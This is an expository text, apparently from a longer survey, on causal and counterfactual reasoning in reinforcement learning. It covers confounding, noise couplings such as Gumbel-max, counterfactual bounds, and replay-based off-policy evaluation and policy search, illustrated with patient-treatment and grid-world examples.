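First, the policy that gathers the data and the policy being learned use the same observations, because both belong to the same agent. This holds even if the agent sometimes explores by acting at random, or learns from a stored record of its own experience.

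Second, these observations then include every cause of the action that could also affect the reward or the next state. The action may still have a hidden cause, such as a random number generator, as long as it affects nothing else.

Third, once the observations $o$ are given, only this private randomness is left to determine the action, and it carries no information about the reward. Conditional and interventional probabilities therefore agree:

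$$P(r\mid o,a)=P(r\mid o,do(a))$$

The same holds for transitions, and therefore for Q-values. In the hockey example, players who learn from their own shots know whether they were healthy. For a healthy player close to the goal, a shot scores half the time, whether the player chose it or the coach ordered it.

Learning online is sufficient for this result but not necessary. It also holds if the agent only evaluates the policy that produced the data, or if everything relevant is visible to everyone. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first learned from records of human games, but both players in those games could see the whole position.

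Confounding is possible when an agent learns a policy from records of someone else's behaviour and that person saw more than the records contain. In *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?*, Schulte and Poupart (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that learns from drone footage of human drivers. The drivers brake when the tail light ahead comes on, but the footage does not show tail lights. For learning from logs, Bareinboim and colleagues require "no unmeasured confounder": every recorded cause of an action must be in the history available to the learner, and the noise in the action must be independent of all other noise. Schulte and Poupart turn this condition into a practical test by asking whether the learner could itself carry out the behaviour policy. By this test, even a program's own logs can be confounded if they omit some of the inputs it acted on.

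The casino example is consistent with this argument. An algorithm that assigns gamblers to machines correctly estimates that each choice wins 30 per cent of the time, but it does worse than it could because it does not observe which machine each gambler was about to choose. Schulte and Poupart reply that people may be unaware of what causes their intentions, but that a computer program's interface defines its possible inputs, so the causes of its choices are unlikely to be hidden from it. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that an intention differs from other observations because it exists only while the natural decision process is running, and a randomised experiment bypasses that process.

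In practice the two positions are close. A program learning alone in a simulator gains nothing from consulting its own intention, because it computed that intention from observations it already has. But if a physician or a shop manager would otherwise make the decision, their judgement may contain information available nowhere else.

Schulte and Poupart claim that online learning needs no separate causal model, except for counterfactual questions that take the observed outcome into account. Suppose a healthy player close to the goal does not shoot, and the team scores a moment later. The goalkeeper must have been injured, so the earlier shot would certainly have gone in, although the conditional probability of scoring was only 1/2.

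## Why one decision process allows many counterfactual answers

An MDP does not determine what would have happened in a particular episode, even if there are no hidden variables and every transition probability is known exactly. For example, the answer of 0.6 for the untreated patient depends on the choice of noise model.

### Three couplings for one patient

Every patient is one of four types. Some recover with or without treatment, some only with it, some only without it, and some in neither case. A trial shows only one outcome per patient, so it does not reveal any patient's type. The table gives three ways of dividing 100 patients among the types. The last column gives the resulting chance that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment.

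| Noise model | Recover either way | Only if treated | Only if untreated | Neither way | Chance under treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ordering | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30/50 = 0.6 |
| Independent noise | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40/50 = 0.8 |
| Reversed ordering | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50/50 = 1.0 |

In all three rows, 80 patients recover if everyone gets treatment and 50 if nobody does. The shared ordering is the earlier line-up, where a single $U$ determines both outcomes. With independent noise, a separate draw decides each outcome, so a patient's failure to recover without treatment gives no information about what would have happened with it. In the reversed ordering, treated patients still recover when $U\le 0.8$, but untreated patients recover when $U>0.5$. Untreated patients who don't recover therefore have $U\le 0.5$, and all of them would have recovered with treatment. A disease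 with two forms could behave roughly like this if the treatment cured one form and aggravated the other.

To find the full range of answers, let $q$ be the share of patients who recover either way. The other three shares are then $0.8-q$, $0.5-q$ and $q-0.3$, in the order of the table. None of them can be negative, so $q$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The answer for the untreated patient is

$$P(r_{a=1}=1\mid a=0,\,r=0)=\frac{0.8-q}{0.5}$$

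which runs from 0.6 at $q=0.5$ to 1 at $q=0.3$. Every value in between is also possible. The recovery rates therefore rule out answers below 0.6 and nothing more.

A coupling of two outcomes is a joint distribution that keeps each outcome's own probabilities. Lorberbom et al. (2021) point out in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* that every SCM implicitly contains a coupling for each pair of actions, because running its function on the same noise, once for each action, yields a pair of outcomes. A counterfactual probability is identifiable if all the SCMs that fit the data and the stated assumptions agree on it, but here they disagree.

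The choice of coupling does not affect averages. In each row, treatment saves 30 more patients than it harms. The Q-value of treating is also the same, because the answers for untreated patients who did and did not recover average 0.8 in every row: 1 and 0.6 in the first, 0.8 and 0.8 in the second, and 0.6 and 1 in the third. But treatment harms 0, 10 or 20 patients in 100, depending on the row, and the chance that a patient who recovered after treatment needed it is 0.375, 0.5 or 0.625.

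### Reordering four outcomes

With more than two outcomes, even a change in the order in which the outcomes are listed can matter. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, there are four possible next states, and the agent can take action $a$ or $a'$:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action $a$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Action $a'$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

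The agent took $a$ and reached state 2. Suppose the model uses the running totals described earlier, with a single uniform number $U$. If it lists the states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then $U$ must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and under $a'$ that interval belongs to state 3. If it lists them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the interval is the same, but under $a'$ it belongs to state 4. Both models reproduce every probability in the table, but the first implies that under $a'$ the agent would certainly have reached state 3, and the second implies state 4.

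State 3 also seems an odd answer. Switching to $a'$ makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged, so it is hard to see why the switch should move an agent from state 2 to state 3.

### Monotonicity and counterfactual stability

With two actions and two outcomes, the usual remedy is to assume monotonicity, which means that if treatment raises the average recovery rate, it never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it. The share of patients who recover only if untreated is then zero, which makes $q=0.5$ and the answer 0.6. Oberst and Sontag describe such assumptions as plausible but untestable. Monotonicity can still be false, as with a drug that saves many people but kills a few through an allergic reaction.

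Counterfactual stability is their generalisation to any number of outcomes. Let $p_i$ and $p'_i$ be the probabilities of outcome $i$ under the actual and the alternative action. If the episode produced outcome $i$, then the alternative action could have produced a different outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

So the switch must multiply the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the four-state example, the factors for states 1 to 4 are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. An agent that reached state 2 could therefore have reached state 2 or state 4 under $a'$, but not state 3.

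With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity and so gives a single answer, but with more outcomes it usually allows several. In this example, the ordering 1, 2, 4, 3 satisfies stability and sends every agent from state 2 to state 4. Another stable coupling leaves all of those agents in state 2, and the increase in state 4 comes from agents in states 1 and 3 instead. The chance that an agent from state 2 reaches state 4 can thus be anything from 0 to 1.

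### The Gumbel-max model

To get a definite answer, Oberst and Sontag propose a specific mechanism, the Gumbel-max SCM. Instead of one noise number per transition, it has one for each possible next state. The model draws $u_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1, sets $g_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$, which has what statisticians call a standard Gumbel distribution, and chooses

$$s_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\,\big(\log p_j+g_j\big)$$

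This selects each state $j$ with probability $p_j$. Equivalently, each state $j$ is assigned the time $(-\log u_j)/p_j$, and the state with the earliest time becomes the next state. A different action changes the probabilities $p_j$ but leaves the random draws $u_j$ the same.

The mechanism satisfies stability because the Gumbel numbers stay fixed when the action changes. If the episode produced $i$, then $\log p_i+g_i>\log p_j+g_j$. If the alternative action would have produced $j$, then $\log p'_j+g_j>\log p'_i+g_i$. Adding the two inequalities cancels the noise and leaves $p'_j/p_j>p'_i/p_i$, which is the stability condition.

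Using the model on a real episode requires noise values consistent with what happened. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws complete sets of Gumbel numbers and keeps only those that reproduce the recorded next state. This wastes many draws when the recorded transition was unlikely. A faster method uses the fact that the highest total, $\max_j(\log p_j+g_j)$, is itself a standard Gumbel variable and is independent of which state attains it:

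1. Draw the highest total and assign it to the recorded state.
2. Draw the totals of the other states from Gumbel distributions shifted by $\log p_j$ and cut off at the highest total.
3. Subtract $\log p_j$ from each total to recover $g_j$.
4. Add $\log p'_j$ and see which state now has the highest total.

Repeating these steps gives an estimate of the counterfactual probabilities.

For the chance that the outcome stays the same, no sampling is necessary. Lorberbom and colleagues show that outcome $i$ occurs under both actions with probability

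$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}\max\left(\frac{p_j}{p_i},\frac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right)}$$

For state 2 in the example, this is $1/(1+1+1.2+2)\approx 0.19$. Dividing by 0.25, the probability of state 2 under $a$, gives 0.77. An agent that reached state 2 under $a$ would therefore also have reached it under $a'$ with probability 0.77, and would otherwise have reached state 4.

This is lower than one might expect, since $a'$ leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged. A maximal coupling, which makes the two outcomes agree as often as possible, would keep all these agents in state 2. Gumbel-max outcomes agree at least half as often as those of a maximal coupling, but not always as often. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no single mechanism can produce a maximal coupling for every pair of distributions over three outcomes.

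The Gumbel-max mechanism comes from research on consumer choice, where the sum $\log p_j+g_j$ can stand for how much a person values option $j$, and the person picks the option with the highest value. Nothing comparable determines a patient's next state, so this origin is no reason to think that the mechanism describes how patients change. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other stable mechanism that could reproduce every discrete distribution, but later work found some. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), Gumbel-max is the only possibility if one assumes a Thurstone model, but this already means assuming most of the mechanism, because in such a model every option has a fixed score plus independent noise and the highest total wins.

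Lorberbom and colleagues openly treat the mechanism as a design choice. They train a family of mechanisms, all with the same transition probabilities, to minimise a chosen quantity such as the variance of an estimated treatment effect. This makes sense for estimating an average, which is the same under every coupling, but low variance is not evidence about what would have happened to a particular patient.

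### Noise monotonicity

Another way to get a definite answer is to put the outcomes in order and assume that the variable is noise-monotonic. This means that a larger noise value never moves it earlier in the order, whatever the values of its direct causes. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2023) shows that this assumption is enough to identify counterfactuals. Given the order and the probabilities, the function must be the running-total rule, up to a relabelling of the noise. With two outcomes, noise monotonicity implies ordinary monotonicity.

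*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) explains that the assumption restricts only the counterfactual distributions, so it does not limit which MDPs or policies one can model. For the same reason, a good fit to the data does not support the assumption. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, object that the running-total rule is very sensitive to the order of the states and does not guarantee stability. The four-state example illustrates both problems. Although health may have a natural order from good to bad, the squares of a grid have none.

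Even with a natural order, the two mechanisms can disagree sharply. Recall the stable patient who went untreated and became critical. The models give these chances for what would have happened with treatment:

| Noise model | Healthy | Stable | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals, healthy to critical | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Independent noise | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

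Both the running-total and the Gumbel-max models satisfy stability here, but one rules out a full recovery and the other makes it the most likely outcome. A hospital estimating how much worse a decision made this patient's outcome would get very different answers depending on which model it used.

### What evidence can decide

Measuring something new can sometimes settle the counterfactual answer when more data of the same kind cannot. Suppose a blood test divides the patients in the original example into two equal groups. In group A, everybody recovers with treatment and 20 per cent recover without it. In group B, 60 per cent recover with treatment and 80 per cent without. The overall recovery rates are still 0.8 and 0.5. But treatment lowers the recovery rate in group B, so at least a fifth of that group recover only if untreated. Monotonicity is therefore false for the patients as a whole.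 Of every 100 patients, 50 would not recover without treatment, and 40 of these belong to group A, where treatment always works. The counterfactual answer for a patient from an unknown group must then be at least 0.8, which excludes the shared ordering.

Monotonicity and stability are thus claims about the world that finer measurement can refute, although they cannot be tested in the original MDP. This is also true of noise monotonicity if its order reflects something real, such as how ill patients are, but if the order is arbitrary, the assumption is a convention. The exact Gumbel form also seems best regarded as a convention, unless there is independent reason to believe that outcomes result from competing noisy scores.

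### When the recorded episode stops mattering

In a long episode, an alternative course of action may lead to states far from those recorded. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, study when the recorded episode stops affecting the counterfactual one. They define the record as having influence at a step if the counterfactual transition probabilities there differ from the MDP's ordinary ones. Without influence, the calculation only predicts what usually happens in the new situation.

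For the Gumbel-max model, they prove a simple sufficient condition for the record to lose its influence. The counterfactual probabilities at a step equal the ordinary ones if no next state is possible under both the recorded state and action and the counterfactual state and action. In terms of the race, the record gives information only about the luck of the runners that took part, and none of them runs in the counterfactual race. Suppose a patient spent day 4 in intensive care but would have been at home by then under another treatment. If the possible next states at home and in intensive care do not overlap, the record of day 4 does not change the probabilities of what would have happened next at home.

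This loss of influence also depends on the coupling. It occurs in the Gumbel-max model because each next state has its own independent noise. In a model with one number $U$ for all states, good luck on day 4 in intensive care would also have meant good luck on day 4 at home.

Kazemi and colleagues propose restricting the search for better actions to paths that the record still influences. Requiring this influence at every step often leaves little besides the recorded path, so they require it at least once in every $k$ steps. Their algorithm searches backwards from the states that were possible along the recorded path, keeps the states that can reach one of these within $k$ steps, and removes actions that might lead outside the set it kept. It then finds the best policy that changes at most $m$ of the recorded actions.

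In one test, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid had fallen into a dangerous square at step 3 of an 11-step record. No better policy was available with $k$ up to 6, but with $k=7$ the agent could reach the goal and get the highest possible value. In a simulated epidemic that began with one infected person and nine susceptible ones, the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Without the restriction, changing only the first action, to vaccinate the infected person, ended the epidemic at once. With the restriction, the best policies let the infection spread further. The restriction also makes the problem smaller. With $k=3$, it reduces the epidemic model from 19,355 states to 43.

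The restriction keeps an explanation close to the recorded case, but it can exclude the action that would have helped most. In the epidemic, vaccinating the first infected person is good advice whether or not the later record is relevant to what happens next.

### Bounds instead of a single answer

Rather than choose a coupling, one can compute the range of answers that all couplings allow. Let $o$ be the probability of the recorded transition and $p$ that of the counterfactual transition in question. The noise values that produce the recorded transition have total probability $o$, and those that would produce the counterfactual one have total probability $p$. The two sets overlap by at least $p+o-1$, if that is positive, and by at most the smaller of $p$ and $o$. Dividing by $o$ gives

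$$\max\left(0,\frac{p+o-1}{o}\right)\;\le\;\tilde P\;\le\;\min\left(1,\frac{p}{o}\right)$$

where $\tilde P$ is the counterfactual probability. For the untreated patient, $o=0.5$ and $p=0.8$, which gives 0.6 to 1 again. If the recorded transition was almost certain, the bounds are narrow, because there was little noise to begin with.

For an entire MDP, the general method optimises over the probabilities of the next-state tables described earlier. A grid with 16 squares and four actions has $16^{64}$ such tables, or about $10^{77}$. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) proves that the optimisation always reduces to short formulas like the one above. The bounds for each counterfactual state-action pair depend only on that pair's transition probabilities and those of the recorded pair. The solutions for separate pairs can always be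 combined into one model.

Over many steps, wide bounds compound and become uninformative. Lally and colleagues therefore add two optional assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts:

- The recorded outcome cannot be less likely in the counterfactual case than its ordinary probability there.
- An outcome that was possible but did not occur cannot be more likely than its ordinary probability.

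In the three-state example that motivates the work, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability of one state from 0.6 to 0.65, even though the agent could have reached that state in the recorded step and did not.

The new assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, is debatable. For the patient who became critical, the two assumptions together give ranges of 0.37 to 0.60 for healthy, 0.07 to 0.30 for stable and 0.10 to 0.33 for critical. The Gumbel-max answer lies within these ranges, but the running-total answer gives "stable" a probability of 0.67, which is too high. Yet the running-total model describes a coherent situation, in which the patients who do worst without treatment also do worst with it. An expert who believes this should drop counterfactual monotonicity, which the method allows.

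The bounds for every transition at every step form an interval counterfactual MDP. To find a robust policy, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\min_{\tilde P_t}\Big[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and the minimum is taken over all transition probabilities within the bounds. If the assumptions hold, the policy's expected return under the true causal model is at least $V_0(s_0)$.

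The experiments cover four environments:

- GridWorld is a 4-by-4 grid with a goal worth 100 and a hazard worth −100. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 in one version and 0.4 in the other.
- In Frozen Lake, the agent has to fetch a frisbee without falling into a hole.
- Sepsis is the patient simulator that Oberst and Sontag built to debug a learned treatment policy, with rewards rescaled to run from −1000 for death to 1000 for discharge.
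- In Aircraft, the agent changes altitude to avoid another plane.

The average widths in the table exclude transitions with an upper bound of zero. The worst-case values are averages over 100 recorded episodes, and the times are for building the counterfactual model.

| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst-case value, robust policy | Worst-case value, Gumbel-max policy | Seconds, bounds | Seconds, Gumbel-max |
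|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld (0.9) | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 | 0.26 | 56 |
| GridWorld (0.4) | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 | 0.34 | 55 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 | 688 | 2,940 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 | 7.0 | 74 |

The robust policy is bound to win a comparison of worst cases because that is what it optimises, so only the size of the gap is informative. It shows how much a policy can lose by relying on the wrong coupling. In Sepsis, this loss is large even though the average interval is only 0.14 wide. The robust policy's caution can also make it miss higher rewards. In the noisier GridWorld, it stays with the recorded actions unless a change is guaranteed to help, while the Gumbel-max policy sometimes earns more reward and sometimes much less. For one Sepsis patient who had died, the Gumbel-max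 policy did better on average.

### Uncertain probabilities as well

These bounds assume that we know the transition probabilities exactly, but in practice we have to estimate them. In an extension from October 2026, Lally and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each transition probability from recorded episodes. They then take the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound over all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within these intervals.

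Suppose a trial shows only that the recovery rate with treatment is between 0.75 and 0.85, and that the failure rate without it is between 0.45 and 0.55. The lower bound for the untreated patient then falls from 0.6 to $(0.75+0.45-1)/0.45\approx 0.44$, and the upper bound is still 1.

If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90 per cent confidence, the counterfactual bounds contain the true counterfactual MDP with at least 90 per cent confidence. This guarantee covers sampling error, but it still depends on stability and counterfactual monotonicity, which the extension builds into its bounds. More data does not make those two assumptions more certain.

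The extension also finds the smallest number of changed actions that guarantees a chosen expected return. In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into a fire. With one changed action, most counterfactual paths avoided the fire but none reached the goal. With two, over 60 per cent reached it, even under an adversarially chosen model. The Gumbel-max version often underestimated how many changes were needed.

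Its speed advantage is less consistent than in the earlier paper. With 100,000 recorded episodes, building the model took 1.7 seconds for each GridWorld, 2.3 for Frozen Lake, 10 for Aircraft and 141 for Sepsis. The Gumbel-max version was slightly faster on the three small grids, but it took 293 seconds for Aircraft and was too slow to run for Sepsis.

An experiment by Lally and colleagues separates the two kinds of uncertainty. In the more predictable GridWorld, the best policy has a true value of 333. They bounded this value by averaging over 100 episodes from a worse policy. The bounds were 183 and 398 with probabilities estimated from 10,000 episodes, 241 and 389 with probabilities estimated from a million, and 249 and 387 with exact probabilities. Nearly all the width that remains after a million episodes therefore comes from the unknown coupling.

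## Splitting expected reward into model-based and counterfactual parts

Lally and colleagues could check their bounds against a policy's true value because the coupling doesn't affect the average of the answers over many episodes. Replaying old episodes is therefore also a way to estimate how well an untried policy would do.

### Three estimates from the same logs

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the expected return of a target policy $\pi$ without running it, using episodes logged under a different policy, the behaviour policy $\mu$.

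One method, importance sampling, keeps the logged returns and reweights them. Each episode counts in proportion to how much more likely it would have been under the target policy:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)}{\mu(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)}$$

The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the method needs no model of the environment. In the patient example, suppose a coin toss decides the logged treatments and the target policy treats everyone. Treated patients get a weight of $1/0.5=2$ and untreated patients a weight of 0. The treated half recovers at a rate of 0.8, so the estimate is $0.5 \times 2 \times 0.8 = 0.8$.

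The weights multiply over time, which makes the method unreliable for long episodes. If the behaviour policy picks at random among five actions for 50 steps, it produces any given sequence of actions about once in $10^{35}$ episodes. If the logs contain no treated patients, reweighting cannot be used to estimate the effect of treatment.

The other two methods use a structural causal model. Let $G(\pi,u)$ be the return when policy $\pi$ runs with noise values $u$. Model-based evaluation draws $u$ from the model's noise distribution $p(u)$, simulates the target policy, and averages the returns. Counterfactual evaluation infers the noise that could have produced a logged episode $\hat\tau$, then replays the episode with the target policy in place of the policy that generated it. It differs from model-based evaluation only in drawing $u$ from $p(u\mid\hat\tau)$ instead of $p(u)$.

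### Why simulation and replay agree on average

If the model is correct, the last two methods have the same expected result. Buesing and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Average the replayed return over all the episodes that the behaviour policy might produce:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau\sim p^\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u\mid\hat\tau)}\big[G(\pi,u)\big]=\int G(\pi,u)\Big(\int p(u\mid\hat\tau)\,p^\mu(\hat\tau)\,d\hat\tau\Big)du=\int G(\pi,u)\,p(u)\,du$$

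The inner integral sums the joint probability of $u$ and $\hat\tau$ over every possible episode, which leaves only the probability of $u$. This is $p(u)$ under either policy, because actions can't change the noise. The right-hand side is the model-based value.

In the example of the line of 100 patients, inferring the noise sorts the patients into groups by what happened to them, and averaging over the logs recombines the groups. For the policy of treating everyone, replay leaves the treated patients' outcomes unchanged, with an average of 0.8. The counterfactual answers for the two groups of untreated patients are 1 and 0.6, which also average 0.8.

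### Choosing a source for each noise variable

The choice between simulation and replay does not have to be all or nothing. A corollary by Buesing and colleagues allows any subset of the noise variables to come from the inferred distribution and the rest from the model. Call the two groups $u_A$ and $u_B$. The noise variables are independent before the episode, so

$$p(u)=p(u_A)\,p(u_B)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau}\big[p(u_A\mid\hat\tau)\big]\,p(u_B)$$

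Inferring $u_A$ and resampling $u_B$ therefore gives the right distribution over the logs as a whole, and the average return is again unbiased. The variables in $u_A$ must be inferred together because conditioning on the episode may make them dependent. The corollary would fail if $u_A$ and $u_B$ were dependent from the start, for example if a patient's hidden constitution affected the noise on both Monday and Tuesday.

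Each noise variable is either drawn from the model (the "model-based" part) or inferred from the record (the "counterfactual" part). The split is between these sources of noise, and the expected reward is not a sum of a model-based amount and a counterfactual amount. Drawing every variable from the model gives ordinary simulation, and inferring every variable gives full replay. Between these extremes, one might infer a patient's illness from the record but redraw the policy's random choices, as Buesing and colleagues do with their agents.

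The split changes which patient an estimate describes. For the untreated patient who did not recover, inferring the illness noise from that outcome gives a 0.6 chance of recovery under treatment. Redrawing the noise gives 0.8, which is the chance for the next patient to arrive, because it does not use this patient's outcome.

### Correcting a wrong noise distribution

With a perfect model, replay does not improve the average. It helps when the model's functions are right but its noise distribution is wrong, because the logs come from the real environment and the noise inferred from them partly reflects the real distribution.

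Suppose the model has the correct cut-offs, so that patients recover when $U\le0.5$ without treatment and when $U\le0.8$ with it. In the model, $U$ is uniform, but this hospital's patients are sicker. Only 30 per cent have $U$ below 0.5, 20 per cent have $U$ between 0.5 and 0.8, and half have $U$ above 0.8. If everyone were treated, 50 per cent would recover, but simulation predicts 80 per cent.

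Replaying the records of untreated patients, 30 per cent of whom recovered, gives an estimate of $0.3+0.7\times0.6=0.72$. Under the model, the patients who recovered would also have recovered with treatment, and the others would have had a 0.6 chance. The estimate is closer to the truth but still far too high. A failure to recover shows only that $U$ was above 0.5, so the 0.6 still depends on the model's uniform distribution for $U$. If the records also contained a test result that revealed $U$ exactly, replay would give the correct 50 per cent. How much of the model's error replay can correct therefore depends on how much the records reveal about the noise.

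Buesing and colleagues tested this by varying the length of the record in their version of Sokoban, in which a filter hides most of the grid. An episode lasts 50 steps, and at each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stays put. It gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and 10 more for solving the level. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

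The true rules for moves, observations and rewards were given, so the only thing left to learn was the distribution of starting levels. This distribution is hard to learn because the game's generator guarantees that every level can be solved, which makes tiles all over the grid depend on one another.

A policy that acted at random produced the logs. The target policies were three versions of a trained neural network with different amounts of added randomness, ranging from nearly perfect to nearly random play. Buesing and colleagues trained separate models to infer the starting level from the first 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 steps of a logged episode. They then ran each target policy on roughly 100,000 inferred levels.

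With 0 recorded steps, which is ordinary model-based evaluation, the errors were large for all three policies. Despite an extensive search over settings, the model kept generating malformed levels, many of them unsolvable, and even a good policy does badly on those. The error fell as the record grew longer. Estimates from full episodes were accurate because nearly every tile had been visible at some point, leaving little uncertainty about the level. Importance sampling failed, with a relative error above 0.8 for every target policy, because random play differs so much from competent play.

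The result is good evidence that real records can make up for a poor distribution over starting conditions, but it provides little evidence about cases where the rules must be learned. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2020) object in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* that the true transition and reward functions may not be available in practice, and they learn the transition function and the noise values from data. *Look Back* (2026) also uses a learned counterfactual world model.

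### Policy search on replayed episodes

The same substitution works for improving a policy. Counterfactually-guided policy search, the algorithm of Buesing and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. Collect episodes in the real environment, using a recent copy of the policy.
2. Infer the noise behind each episode, which in Sokoban is the starting level.
3. Simulate new attempts at that same level.
4. Train the policy to imitate the attempts, giving more weight to those with high returns.

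In the last step, attempt $i$, which followed trajectory $\tau_i$ and earned return $G_i$, gets the weight

$$c_i=e^{G_i}\,\frac{P(\tau_i\mid\pi_{\text{old}})}{P(\tau_i\mid\lambda)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the current policy and $\lambda$, the planner, is whatever generated the attempts. The new policy is the $\pi$ that maximises $\sum_i c_i\log P(\tau_i\mid\pi)$. The exponential makes successful attempts count for much more, and the ratio corrects for the difference between the planner and the current policy. In the experiment, 64 copies of the agent gathered data, and the planner made ten attempts at each inferred level. The planner was a mixture of the current policy and an expert trained beforehand, with the expert's share shrinking over time.

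Counterfactually-guided search learned better policies than two alternatives that differed only in how they obtained levels. One sampled levels from the learned distribution without using any record. The other inferred them from the first observation of each episode, which precedes any action, so it used no hindsight. Both often trained on unsolvable levels. Counterfactually-guided search also outperformed a model-free algorithm given the same amount of real data, but this comparison is less informative because that algorithm did not have the true rules of the game.

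Some older algorithms do something similar. Guided Policy Search is a special case in which the agent sees the full state, each next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the coefficients of that function are the noise. The algorithm infers the coefficients from successive recorded states and computes the best policy for them. Stochastic Value Gradient methods also infer noise from successive states, then hold it fixed and calculate how the return would change if the policy's parameters changed slightly. Buesing and colleagues take the practical success of Guided Policy Search as further evidence that anchoring a model in real episodes helps.

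### When replay inherits the model's error

Replay cannot correct a model's wrong functions, because it uses those same functions to compute the new outcomes. A model fitted to the records of the clinic that gave treatment 0 to its oldest patients wrongly predicts that this treatment cures nobody. Replaying the patients who got treatment 1, with treatment 0 instead, would give the same wrong answer, however carefully one inferred their noise.

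Replay can also add nothing when the model was fitted to the same records being replayed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives a simple example in which the model is an ordinary linear regression and each record's inferred noise is its residual (the actual outcome minus the predicted one). Replay predicts the outcome under the new policy and adds the residual back. If the regression has an intercept, the residuals sum to zero, so the average is exactly the model-based estimate. Similarly, if the model's 0.8 and 0.5 in the patient example were counted from the same logs, replay returns 0.8 again. In longer episodes the two estimates may not match exactly, but there is no reason to expect replay to remove the model's errors.

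Reweighting the residuals restores the correction. If $\hat f(x,a)$ is the predicted outcome for a patient with features $x$ and treatment $a$, $y_i$ is the recorded outcome, and $\rho_i$ is the importance weight, the estimate becomes

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_i\hat f(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac1n\sum_i\rho_i\big(y_i-\hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)$$

The second term measures the model's error on the actions the target policy would choose. Adding it gives the "doubly robust" estimator, so called because it is unbiased if either the outcome model or the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct. The survey tests this estimator on simulated one-step decisions whose effect varies from case to case, with 1,000 records in each of 20 runs and the behaviour policy's probabilities known. When the regression left out that variation, its estimate had a bias of −0.072, which the second term reduced to 0.002. The root-mean-square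 error fell from 0.093 to 0.076, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone. When the regression was correct, the second term raised the error from 0.056 to 0.065. The survey labels this estimator "counterfactual" but distinguishes it from the replay method of Buesing and colleagues.

Outside information can also come from human annotators. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) supplements the logs with their estimates of what would have happened if a different action had been taken. According to the survey, this reduced the error in a sepsis simulator from 0.113 to 0.013, provided that the annotations were correct.

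Long episodes also limit replay, because the recorded episode can stop influencing some steps, in the sense of Kazemi and colleagues. At those steps, replay is the same as simulating from the model, so errors in the model's probabilities have their full effect.

### Dividing a gain among episodes

Even when replay gives the same total as simulation, it attaches a share of that total to each recorded episode. Oberst and Sontag use this to break down the difference between two policies:

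$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[G]=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\tau\sim p^\mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u\mid\hat\tau)}\big[G(\pi,u)\big]-G(\hat\tau)\Big]$$

For $N$ logged episodes, the estimated gain is the average difference between each episode's replayed return and its actual return. The derivation subtracts the same expression for $\mu$ from the earlier result for $\pi$. Replaying an episode under its own policy, with noise consistent with the record, reproduces the episode exactly, so the $\mu$ expression reduces to the recorded return. The same formula holds within any group of episodes that share a first observation, since no action precedes that observation.

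In the patient example, take the records of 100 untreated patients, 50 of whom recovered, and ask what treating all of them would have changed. The answer depends on which of the three couplings from the previous section is right:

| Coupling | Average change, recovered patients | Average change, unrecovered patients | Total gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ordering | 0 | +0.6 | 0.3 |
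| Independent noise | −0.2 | +0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reversed ordering | −0.4 | +1.0 | 0.3 |

Each group contains half the patients, so each row averages to 0.3, the difference between the two recovery rates. The logs and the model determine the total but not how to divide it.

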